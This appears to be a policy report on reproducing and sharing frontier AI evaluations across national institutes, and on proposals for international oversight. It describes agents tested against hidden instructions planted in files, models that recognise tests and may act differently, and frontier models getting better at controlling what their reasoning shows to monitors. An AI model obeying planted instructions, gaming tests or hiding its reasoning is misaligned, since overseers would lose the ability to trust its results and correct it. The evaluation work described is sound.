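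Singapore led the first set, which tested two unnamed models as agents in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third kind required care, such as posting a file of tweets when one included a password. An agent passed a task by refusing it if it was malicious and completing it safely otherwise. On average, the larger model passed 46% of the tasks and the smaller one 23%.

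Grading agents was harder than grading chatbots. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks, and a second judge on 23% to 41%. In one case the judges labeled a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. The human graders also disagreed among themselves, for example about whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

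The Farsi results show how a weak model can look safe. Both models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but the Canadian team thought this was because they were less able to carry out the instructions in Farsi. It expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved. An authority that relied on the Farsi score would be relying on a weakness that the next version might not have.

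Seah and colleagues gave more weight to patterns in the agents' behaviour than to these exact scores, because each score comes from a single run and a difference of two percentage points amounts to about three tasks.

Britain led the second set of tests, which covered hacking, and the EU's AI Office and Australia also ran them. The tests used puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden piece of text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. One collection, Cybench, has 40 professional-level puzzles, and the other, Intercode, has 79 easier ones. The three bodies began with the same settings and ten attempts per puzzle, then changed one setting at a time to see which ones affected the results.

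Most of the changes to the test setup, including new instructions, the loss of one tool and a doubled allowance of text, had no large effect on how often the agents succeeded. The choice of puzzles had a very large effect. The model called E succeeded in about 68% of its attempts on Intercode and 11% on Cybench. "Temperature", which controls how random a model's output is, also affected Model E, whose score on Intercode fell by 39% between the lowest and highest settings. The other model, F, hardly changed. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models, but its statistical analysis points to E.) The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) says that small changes in design can significantly affect results. That is true of some changes and some models, but a tester cannot easily tell in advance which ones.

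The tests also had faults. A keyword search found signs of technical trouble, such as missing files, in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. One puzzle referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues warn that such faults may have made the models look less capable than they were, and a foreign official who received only the final scores could not have detected the faults.

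### One test, built twice

The members mostly divided the work in those exercises, so the results show little about what happens when two authorities each run a whole evaluation of an agent. Singapore and South Korea tried this in 2026. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 office tasks that could lead an agent to reveal private information. In one, the agent has to send an outside company a summary of a meeting, using notes that mention a plan to sue that company.

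The two institutes used the same tasks, grading criteria, AI judge and three models, but each built its own software to run the test. Singapore connected the agents to imitation or local services, while Korea also used some live ones. The systems also differed in how an agent could ask the simulated user a question. The table shows how often each model completed a task correctly without mishandling any data.

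| Who wrote the tasks | Model | Result in Singapore | Result in Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| Singapore | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
| Singapore | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| Korea | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| Korea | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs of results agree to within five points. In the sixth, the results for Model B on Singapore's tasks differ by 23 points. Each result comes from 60 runs, so chance could explain part of the gap but probably not all of it. If a buyer required a model to succeed half the time, Model B would have qualified in Singapore and failed in Korea.

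Nearly all of that gap was in how often the model did the job correctly. It handled the data safely in every run in Singapore and in 98% of runs in Korea. But a model that stops halfway may never reach a step where it could leak data. For this reason, 5.5% of the safety checks on Model B did not apply in Korea, compared with none in Singapore. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many checks did not apply.

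Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce with independently built systems, even after both sides have tried to align them. Most pairs of authorities would start with much less in common.

### How hard the tester tries

Differences in elicitation probably cause the most serious disagreements. A tester can ask once in plain words, or spend weeks looking for the instructions, tools and settings that get the best performance. Too little effort makes a model look weaker than it is. A model can also look stronger than it is if testers adjust their instructions using the same questions that produce the final score. The first guidance document from the network (now abbreviated NAAIMES), *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), describes this reuse of questions as one of the most common and consequential mistakes, and suggests using 70–80% of the questions for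 adjustment and keeping the rest for the final test.

The number of attempts is the easiest part of elicitation to put into figures. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 5% of attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. It fails 95% of the time, so the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of seeing at least one success is 1 minus that number:

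| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

Suppose Canada and Britain both restrict any model that completes the task even once in testing. Canada gives the model one attempt and Britain gives it 50. There is an 88% chance that Canada clears the model and Britain restricts it (0.95 × 0.923), although both have tested it honestly against the same threshold.

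Britain can resolve the disagreement by sending the number of successes and attempts. From "3 successes in 50 attempts", Canadian officials can estimate how likely the model is to succeed in any given number of attempts, which they can't do from "failed" alone. A report of no successes also means little without the number of attempts, because a model that succeeds 26% of the time would still fail every attempt in about one in 20 tests of ten attempts.

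A real model's success rate varies from task to task. An average of 5% over 20 tasks could mean that the model always completes one task and never completes the others, in which case more attempts would reveal nothing new. But repetition often mattered in the third exercise. On 45 of the 79 Intercode puzzles, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

The right number of attempts depends on who might misuse the model. A criminal who wants to break into a server can run 50 attempts overnight and see at once which one worked, so the 92% figure is relevant. Someone trying to make a pathogen may need months in a laboratory to learn that the instructions were wrong, so the 5% figure is closer to the real danger.

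Authorities may also have legal reasons to put different amounts of effort into an evaluation. EU law requires regulators to keep their demands proportionate. Researchers at the AI Office and the Commission's research centre treat this as a trade-off between how much an evaluation reveals and how burdensome it is (summarised in European Commission, 2026). The AI Office might therefore stop testing where the British institute, which has no such statute to apply, would continue.

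### What the testers have in front of them

Two authorities can also test the same weights with different safeguards, as with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. NAAIMES therefore asks evaluators to record whether the safeguards were on and what they did to bypass them.

The company that runs the model for the tester can also affect the results. Some providers store the weights less precisely to save money, or limit how much text the model can take in at once, and either can weaken the model. NAAIMES recommends running a small trial first to see whether the scores roughly match those the developer has published. This catches a faulty setup, but it also makes the developer's figures the reference point for an independent test.

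A model can also change after it is tested. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, note that many AI products use a model from another firm, which may update it without notice. An authority that receives a test result therefore needs to know exactly which version of the model was tested.

### Tests that do not resemble use

Evaluators usually test agents in a simulation so that mistakes harm nobody, but the simulation is often imperfect. In the third exercise, a mock version of the code-sharing site GitHub rejected search commands that work on the real site. The agents kept using those commands and failed. Some of the hidden malicious instructions were so unconvincing that agents copied them as ordinary text without treating them as instructions, which counted as resisting the attack.

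A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. One agent in the third exercise invented an identity and used it to apply for an American social security number, while describing the task as a simulation. Baek and colleagues found such remarks in only one scenario. More recent models seem to recognise tests more often, and OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of this.

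Testers cannot rely on a model's output to show whether it recognised a test. NAAIMES cautions that a model may have done so even if nothing it wrote suggests it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are getting better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to do so.

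A model that behaves well only because it has recognised the test would get the same good score from every authority that used it. This weakens the case for accepting a foreign result that looks reassuring.

### What the network has agreed

The network's members met in San Diego in December 2025 and, in February 2026, published what they had agreed on. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, and explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work. They should match elicitation to the test's purpose, such as finding the best a model can do or seeing how it performs in ordinary use. They should also check transcripts for problems, state how uncertain the results are, report each test separately, and consider other languages and cultures. Non-specialists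 should be able to understand the main findings.

These principles are sound, but so general that the American, British and Singaporean teams could have followed nearly all of them in 2024 and still got three different scores on the reading test. The American announcement, NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, also makes clear that the principles concern automated evaluations, in which software grades the answers.

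The members left five questions open:

- Should every test rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm in the real world?
- What should evaluators do first when time and money are short?
- Which information should they share, and which should they keep secret?
- How flexible should a standard report be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, including its tools and safeguards, and not just the model?

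The first question matters most for recognition. Supporters say that risk models tie a test to a concrete danger. The objection in San Diego was that some evaluations, such as those that compare models on public benchmarks, do not measure risk at all. That is a good reason not to demand a risk model for a mathematics test, but a weak one for doing without it when a government may take a product off sale because of the result. Without a risk model, Canada could accept a British score for writing exploits, but it would not know whether to worry about one success in 50.

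In July 2026 the network met again in Seoul and completed the guidance document, which turns some of the principles into detailed advice for independent evaluators. It doesn't cover how to interpret results, test safeguards, test agents, or measure whether a model really helps a person do something harmful. Most of the evidence that a frontier model is too dangerous to release would come from those kinds of test. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the members will address agent testing next.

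Individual members have also published answers to some of the open questions. The French institute advises evaluators with few resources to start from the decision at hand and ask which results would change it. They can then run a small test first and test further only if it finds something. This would suit a small country that wants to know whether a foreign evaluation is good enough, though a test with few attempts could easily miss a 5% success rate.

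### No agreed line between safe and dangerous

Governments have not agreed on risk thresholds, so even identical scores would not lead them to the same decisions. The NSA's thresholds are classified, and the EU's code of practice leaves much of the choice to developers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, each company that signs the code writes its own framework, which sets out its risk categories and what triggers an evaluation.

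These frameworks overlap but do not match. Anthropic has CB-1 and CB-2, OpenAI's framework of April 2025 used "High" and "Critical", and Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels". A regulator cannot directly convert one company's level into another's, because the companies use different tests and describe the danger in different words. Lee and colleagues found the same problem across the field, where a claim of "robustness" may mean something quite different from one team to another.

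In 2024, outside researchers urged the network to seek consensus on safety practices, particularly companies' safety frameworks (Adan, Guest and Araujo, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*). Two years later, the network has agreed on how to run some tests but not on what score should cause alarm. It may have been wise to avoid the subject, because a group of technical institutes has no authority to decide how much risk Kenya or France should accept.

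An agreed threshold would still need a rule about uncertainty. The Canadian institute gives an example in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED). If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, its true score on similar questions probably lies between 74% and 89%. Suppose the limit is 85%. One authority clears the model because 83% is below the limit, while a more cautious one restricts it because the true score could be as high as 89%. They disagree only about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

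Formal standards are developing slowly. The European standards bodies missed their original April 2025 deadline for standards on high-risk AI systems, and standards for general-purpose models are not due until August 2027 at the earliest. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025), of the European Commission's research centre, say that robust, standardised safety benchmarks still need to be developed and that public policy should encourage this. In the United States, the companies that signed the White House accord have until the end of January 2027 to adopt basic internal rules, which can differ between companies.

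Regulators do not yet have a small set of tests that several of them trust, with an agreed way of reading the scores, even though AI standards are plentiful. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) refers to a collection of more than 1,400 AI-related standards, and describes companies that do not know which to follow or whom to hire to check that they comply.

### The results that governments are least likely to share

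An authority needs details of a foreign test to reuse its result, but for the worst dangers, those details are dangerous to reveal. A good test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent may contain correct answers about nerve agents, and a full account of a jailbreak lets readers repeat it. Publication can also ruin a test, because the questions may end up in the training data of later models, which will then score well without having the ability being tested.

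The Canadian institute favours openness by default but would give three audiences different amounts of detail. The public would learn enough to understand the finding. Trusted bodies, such as governments and members of the network, could see more, under controls. Developers might get everything they need to fix the problem. When evaluators cannot release their test questions, they can describe how they wrote and checked them, and perhaps add invented examples.

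This would help with moderately sensitive tests, but less so when other authorities need the secret details to believe the result. If the British institute tells Canada that it has found a serious jailbreak but not how it works, Canada cannot check whether the developer has fixed it or whether its own testers had already found it. Officials who consider a country trustworthy in general may still refuse to send it a working attack on power stations.

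Secrecy also limits what the joint exercises can show. They used mostly public tests and models that anyone can download, and none of the three covered biological weapons. The published evidence on how well institutes reproduce one another's work therefore comes from the results that governments have least reason to hide. The British and American institutes may have better evidence from private work, but other countries cannot rely on it because they have not seen it.

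### Wait for the science, or start with the data

One response is to recognise no foreign results until the methods improve. The Singaporean and Korean institutes cooperated closely, yet their figures for one result differed by 23 points. A government that accepted foreign verdicts now would also be accepting choices about prompts, attempts and grading that it had never examined. Early recognition could also entrench poor methods. Once companies have designed their work around a recognised test, they have a reason to defend it and to train their models to do well on it. The Canadian institute warns that overly rigid reporting can encourage this sort of gaming.

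The other response is to recognise methods and data now and leave the verdicts to each country. Its supporters can point out that the institutes discovered most of these problems by working together. The American and Singaporean scores on the mathematics test differed by 6.5 points before the teams exchanged code and by 0.2 points afterwards. If each had worked alone, Singapore's team might still believe its first figure. Waiting would also hurt countries that cannot test at all. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote some of the fraud tasks and helped analyse the hacking results, but other members ran the tests. Without foreign data, such a country would have to depend on what developers say about their own models.

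The second view is stronger, provided that "data" means more than a score. Another authority could spot a misnamed file or recalculate the result for 50 attempts if it had the transcripts, the number of attempts, the model version, the state of the safeguards and the grading rules, but not if it had only the score. The argument for waiting is still convincing for verdicts, although the science may never settle as supporters of waiting hope, because each generation of models needs harder tests.

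If each country reaches its own verdict, Canada could allow the sale of a model that Britain bans on the same evidence, and each government would face pressure to follow the more lenient one. They could limit this by agreeing to exchange transcripts when their results conflict, before either makes a final decision.

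## Proposals for international rules, certification and testing

Exchanging transcripts would still leave all safety judgments to national governments. Some researchers and heads of government want an international body to handle part of the oversight, whether setting the standard, obtaining access, running the tests, judging the results or acting on them. By early December 2026 no such body had the right to examine a frontier model, but the number of proposals was growing.

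### What is worth doing internationally

International agreements are slow and costly to negotiate, so it makes sense to ask which parts of AI policy need one. In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024) took nine policy areas and asked how far four factors give states a reason to cooperate in each:

- Cross-border harm: one country's mistakes hurt people in others.
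- Regulatory arbitrage: companies can escape strict rules by moving to a country with weaker ones.
- Uneven capacity: some governments cannot do the work alone.
- Interoperability: companies and regulators lose time when national systems do not fit together.

They found strong benefits for model evaluations, incident monitoring, risk management procedures, oversight of companies that rent out computing power, and ways of showing where content came from. The benefits were lower or mixed for data privacy, the origins of training data, the distribution of chips, and reducing bias.

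The events of 2026 support this finding for model evaluations, though not equally on all four factors. A criminal can use a model released in one country to attack hospitals in any other. The joint exercises showed uneven capacity and inconsistent results. Arbitrage looks like a weaker reason for now, since the June order did not drive Anthropic out of the United States.

Sharing methods and data would do much to solve the problems of capacity and interoperability, and it would not require any government to accept outside authority. Cross-border harm and regulatory arbitrage are harder to address because the rules must also bind states that do not want them. The proposals differ mainly in how they would get those states to join.

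### Certifying states instead of models

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, would do it through trade. Their design works in five steps:

1. States agree on minimum standards for how a government must oversee civilian AI.
2. A new International AI Organization checks whether each state's oversight meets them.
3. It certifies the states that pass. It does not certify companies or models.
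4. Certified states ban imports from uncertified ones if AI forms part of the product or its supply chain. They can also stop exporting specialised chips to them.
5. The organization can make both bans a condition of certification, so that no member can trade freely with outsiders and keep its certificate.

Suppose Canada drops its 30-day test and joins. It no longer examines Fable 5 and only checks whether the United States has a certificate. If it does, Canada relies on American oversight and lets Anthropic sell the model. Today the United States would probably not qualify, because its reviews before release are voluntary and a useful standard would presumably require more. Canada would then have to block Fable 5 and every other American model until the United States changed its rules. Anthropic could not fix this by testing more carefully, so it would have a strong reason to lobby for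 regulation in the United States.

The proposal by Trager and colleagues borrows from existing international bodies. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines. The Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, and the listing makes banks elsewhere more cautious about them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer is a closer precedent. Its parties banned imports of the harmful chemicals from countries outside the treaty, unless those countries could show they were meeting its limits. Every country eventually joined, although cheap substitutes and financial aid helped along with the import ban.

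The pressure a ban puts on a country to join depends on the share of its AI exports that members buy. Suppose a country's developers earn $20 billion a year abroad, and proper oversight would cost that country $3 billion a year. If members buy 10% of those exports, a ban costs the country $2 billion a year and it stays out. If they buy 25%, the ban costs $5 billion and the country has a reason to join. The threshold is 15% ($3 billion divided by $20 billion). The ban also hurts members, who give up some of the best models, including ones they would use to repair their own software. A small group that started early would therefore lose a lot and gain little influence. It could avoid this by delaying the ban until members made up an agreed share of the market, much as the Montreal Protocol took effect only once countries with two-thirds of world consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified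 it.

The ban would also be hard to enforce. A customs officer can stop a robot, and a regulator can order Anthropic to block Canadian subscribers. But hardly anyone could tell that a foreign engineer had used an uncertified model to design a car part, and people can download open weights from anywhere. Because the ban depends on the seller's home country, the members would also need to make it comply with WTO rules, most likely by using one of the exceptions.

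Deciding which jurisdictions deserve a certificate would be no easier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that countries regulate much the same subjects in very different ways. Of the 17 jurisdictions that define general-purpose AI, only the EU and South Korea use a property of the model and add a numerical threshold. The others use a written description or the kind of content a model produces. A certifier would therefore have to judge whether each regulatory system works, not just compare laws. That is hard even in aviation. An auditor visiting the FAA in early 2017 would very likely have missed how poorly the agency understood MCAS, the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX.

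### Chips as the price of admission

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, also proposes that an international body certify national regimes, but makes computing power the reward for certification. He starts with domestic regulation, under which developers would notify their government before a very large training run and show how they protect the model's weights from theft. Auditors would receive reports on how the biggest data centres use their chips. In time, regulators could use independent evaluations to decide whether a developer may release a high-risk model.

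Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would align and monitor these national regimes. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, states without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. He also proposes an American-led partnership of governments and companies that would eventually train the largest models itself, in well-guarded facilities.

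The agency would develop from the network of testing institutes in five phases: first evaluations, a stronger network, safeguards negotiated at AI summits, monitoring of compliance, and trial inspections of data centres. Belfield expects the scheme to take years or decades. Two years on, the network is somewhere in the second phase.

Chips are easier to control than software because few companies make them. According to Belfield, each of the sensitive goods covered by nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. But Dennis and colleagues rate the benefits of international action on chip distribution as lower or mixed. The two findings may be compatible, since a handful of states can restrict chips without other states' agreement.

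That concentration also limits what the agreement could achieve. The threat of losing access to advanced chips would put pressure on countries that have to import them, but it would not persuade the United States, which designs most of them and already controls their export, to regulate its own developers. The import ban that Trager and colleagues propose would at least cost those developers some sales.

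Control over chips also weakens as developers learn to do more with fewer of them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) cites 2023 estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in four years, one-hundredth as much. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) adds that a developer can make up for a smaller training run by letting the model work longer on each answer or try many times. Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less compelling if large amounts of computing were no longer needed. The agreement could therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability, perhaps by enough to matter, but not prevent it.

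### Inspectors with the power to pause

Both certification designs leave the testing of models to national bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty with more international control. Any model trained with more than an agreed amount of computing would need audits of the model itself and of its developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee these audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

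Of the three designs, only this one moves the power to act against a developer from the state to the international level. It would also cover models still in testing, such as the ones behind the Hugging Face break-in. A certificate for the developer's home country would have done little about the break-in unless national law also covered internal use.

The hardest question is who may order a pause. If a majority of institutes can order one, several foreign governments could together stop an American company's most valuable project, and the US Senate would have to consent to a treaty that allowed this. If every member has a veto, the developer's own government can block a pause to protect it. A compromise would let the network order a pause of a few weeks and leave any longer pause to the developer's government, which would have to give its reasons publicly.

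The institutes would also need legal powers that most of them lack. Ho and colleagues describe a more cautious version, an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set standards and help states apply them. It might also monitor compliance through audits or certificates if states later agreed.

### The call of September 2026

Governments have so far asked for much less. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its first list of supporters had 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

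The statement calls on companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory pre-deployment testing and enough access for qualified independent evaluators. It calls on governments to coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure every region has access to trusted evaluation. It also calls on UN member states to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

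The proposed institution would clearly set the standard, the first of the five tasks. "Enable verification" could mean anything from keeping a list of approved evaluators to sending inspectors. If the institution convened states, they would still decide whether to act. Someone would also have to notice that a model had crossed the threshold before the institution could convene them, and the text doesn't give it its own access to models.

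The call is not binding. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that it creates no agency, sets no thresholds and starts no testing regime. It also asks companies for "mandatory" testing, though only a legislature can make testing mandatory. Most of the signatories could pass such a law now for models sold in their own markets, and those in the EU already have a law that requires developers to evaluate the most capable models.

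### The Paris Call and its signatories

France, which had stayed out in September, held its own meeting on 9 November. About 50 leaders, executives and researchers took part, most by video, and agreed on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

Governments have published different lists of who signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

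The figure of six is almost certainly right for those first two days. Arab 48 lists the eight countries whose leaders joined France at the meeting. Those eight and France are the same nine countries as on the Dutch list, so the Dutch government seems to have published the participants as signatories. Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, also reports that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, did not sign. Her chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, said Japan did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage. The text remains open, so more countries may sign.

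The lists of companies also differ slightly. Canada names ten, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, while the Dutch list omits the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Arab 48 found no official EU representative among the participants, which is strange because the European Commission has stronger legal powers over these models than any other Western authority.

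The French and Dutch versions say the participants agreed on an urgent need for results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management and "verification", while the Canadian version omits verification. The rest of the text does not rely on the word, but of the four terms it would matter most to anyone planning inspections.

The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and build a public repository of them. This is close to what Christoph wanted from a common file. The signatories also recognise that the network of testing institutes can help make results comparable, and they call for rapid alerts about serious incidents and safe channels for employees to report dangers.

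Developers promise to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also commit to mechanisms for shutting down models they control, including models in training or internal use. The shutdown commitment goes beyond most release rules and addresses the kind of failure seen at Hugging Face, but it would help only if somebody noticed the problem in time.

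The Paris Call therefore makes part of the first task international and encourages countries to pool the results of the third, but access stays voluntary. Safety standards are those "established or recognized by competent national authorities", so judging and acting remain national tasks. Because a standard need only be "recognized", a country without its own experts can comply by adopting a foreign one.

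According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, the declaration contains no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, objected that it lacks enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. These criticisms are accurate, but the promise to publish results in one format is specific enough for outsiders to check, unlike most of the September call. The signatories will have broken that promise if no repository exists by the end of 2027.

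### Canada, the EU and the Manchester Compact

Canada has also proposed a Technology Stability Board. Its name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis and which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, chaired from 2011 to 2018. The FSB brings together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It monitors risks to the financial system, recommends standards and organises peer reviews of members' progress. It cannot force members to adopt its recommendations, but many have become national law.

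A similar technology board would make the standard international and let governments question one another's oversight. National bodies would still obtain access to models, test them, judge the results and act on them. The comparison has a weakness because central banks already had legal powers over banks and could put the board's advice into effect, while CAISI and the British institute have no such powers over developers.

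On 1 December, EU ministers called for an international pact. Their call does not bind other countries, and governments would still have to negotiate the terms. The EU would probably have to join any such pact itself, alongside or instead of its member states, because the AI Act has already harmonised much of this field. The EU would contribute a working law with fines, which the other sponsors lack. The danger for the EU is that the United States would sign only a text weaker than the Act and then ask Europe to lower its requirements to match.

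Britain has the most detailed plan. Andy Burnham told the UN in September that he would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek "a single set of global principles and standards", as quoted in NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). On 30 November he gave a parliamentary committee more details. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* sets out four safeguards that he wants leaders to adopt as a "Manchester Compact" at their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027:

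- People keep control of AI systems and can intervene when something goes wrong.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents.
- Independent experts assess how well companies manage those risks.
- The public benefits from AI, for instance in medicine.

The AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards for the first task before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's help with independent evaluation. The third safeguard is closer to an audit of the company than to a test of its models, so a developer could pass without any outsider learning what its newest model can do. A G20 declaration would not be a treaty, and each government would decide how to carry it out.

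Burnham's timetable looks slow given his own warning. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes a letter in which the institute told him it had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. He accepted that the world could not wait until the summit to act. The summit is almost a year after his speech, and developers could release several more models in that time.

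Britain also wants the agreement before it legislates at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), although members of Parliament are pressing for stronger domestic oversight. One argument for this order is that a British law might only encourage developers to stop sharing models with the institute. But Burnham would be asking other countries to guarantee independent scrutiny that British law does not guarantee either. A short law giving the institute a right of access to models on sale in Britain would make his proposal more credible.

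The G20 includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, so either could block the text. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both countries. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek article based on Politico's reporting, uses the phrase "coalition of the willing", which suggests that a smaller group might go ahead. Norway, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates signed the September call but are not G20 members, so Britain would have to invite them.

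### What the United States and China want

The American government rejects international control of AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States would not accept central control by international bodies. A year later, two days before the 21-country statement, Trump promised to prevent the "destruction" of the AI industry, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026).

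This position rests on practical concerns as well as ideology. American companies build most of the leading models, so international rules would apply mainly to them, and other governments would write much of those rules. Officials also fear that China would sign the rules and ignore them. The United States cooperates when it can choose its partners and leave when it wants, as in the network of testing institutes and its agreements with allies. It could probably accept common test methods much sooner than inspections by foreign officials.

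China supports an international body in principle. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 backed discussions within the UN on an institution to govern AI, while stressing respect for national sovereignty. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China wanted to base in Shanghai. The organization would help countries share technology and skills and align their rules and technical standards more closely, while respecting differences in national policy.

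This would make part of the first task international and leave the other four with states. It would clearly appeal to poorer countries, which would get training and technology as well as rules. It would not let foreigners inspect Chinese developers, and China signed neither the September statement nor the Paris Call. The Chinese government can therefore support global governance without accepting much outside scrutiny. The United States is more openly hostile to global bodies, but the British institute has had far more access to American companies' models than to Chinese ones.

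The US and Chinese governments also meet in different groups. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* reports that, apart from child safety, the G7, which does not include China, concentrated in 2026 on supply chains, incident sharing and infrastructure. The leaders' texts did not mention the G7's own reporting framework for AI developers, although ministers had updated it that May.

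Direct talks may achieve more in the short run. On 20 September, American and Chinese economic officials discussed setting up a channel for raising concerns about AI. Such a channel would not make any of the five tasks international, but if an agent escaped from a laboratory in either country, a prompt warning would be more useful than a shared definition of "frontier". Neither side would have to show the other its models.

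### The objections to an international body

An international tester could leak secrets. Its staff would come from many countries, possibly including rivals, and would handle model weights, unpublished jailbreaks and tests about weapons. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company's security was likely to stop organised cybercriminals, let alone a capable state, and a new agency would hardly do better at first. Its inspectors could work on the developer's premises and take away only their findings, so no second copy of the weights would be needed. A body that certifies states needs even less information, mostly laws, staffing records and a sample of past evaluations. The risk of leaks is therefore a serious objection to the treaty with a power to pause, but a fairly minor one to certification.

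Slowness is a problem for every design. Ho and colleagues doubt that an international organisation could set standards fast enough to keep up with AI, and *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) warns of creating an institution that is slow and brittle. Negotiators can reduce the problem by putting only procedures in the treaty and leaving the technical limits to a body that meets often. Parties to the Montreal Protocol can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, without ratifying a new treaty. Governments should still keep the right to act first and explain later, as they do in aviation.

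Companies may capture the international body, because they employ most of the people who understand the models. Developers signed the Paris Call beside the governments that are supposed to oversee them, and several of Ho's co-authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A standard written without developers might be useless, and their involvement does not make the proposals wrong. But one company can influence a national agency more easily than a body with 30 members. The bigger risk to the international body is probably capture by a powerful state, which could fill the key posts and threaten to withdraw its models or money.

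Enforcement is weakest against the states that matter most. Ansari examined 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting how people run AI models. Working commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself and wanted to evade the rules. An agreement could still control companies that depend on foreign customers, and it could make secret projects more expensive. It could not give the United States much assurance about a Chinese military laboratory, or China much assurance about an American one. Negotiators who promised such assurance would lose support for the parts of the agreement that do work.

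The last objection is that states would lose control over their own safety and industry. The American and Chinese governments both raise this objection in different ways, and Japan's reluctance to commit to one approach is a milder version. The objection applies mainly to giving an international body the power to act, since a state can follow a common standard or accept foreign data and still make its own decision. Most countries also have less sovereignty to lose than the word suggests, as the June shutdown of Fable 5 showed. A body that only required the United States to give notice and hear its allies before acting would give them more control than they have now.

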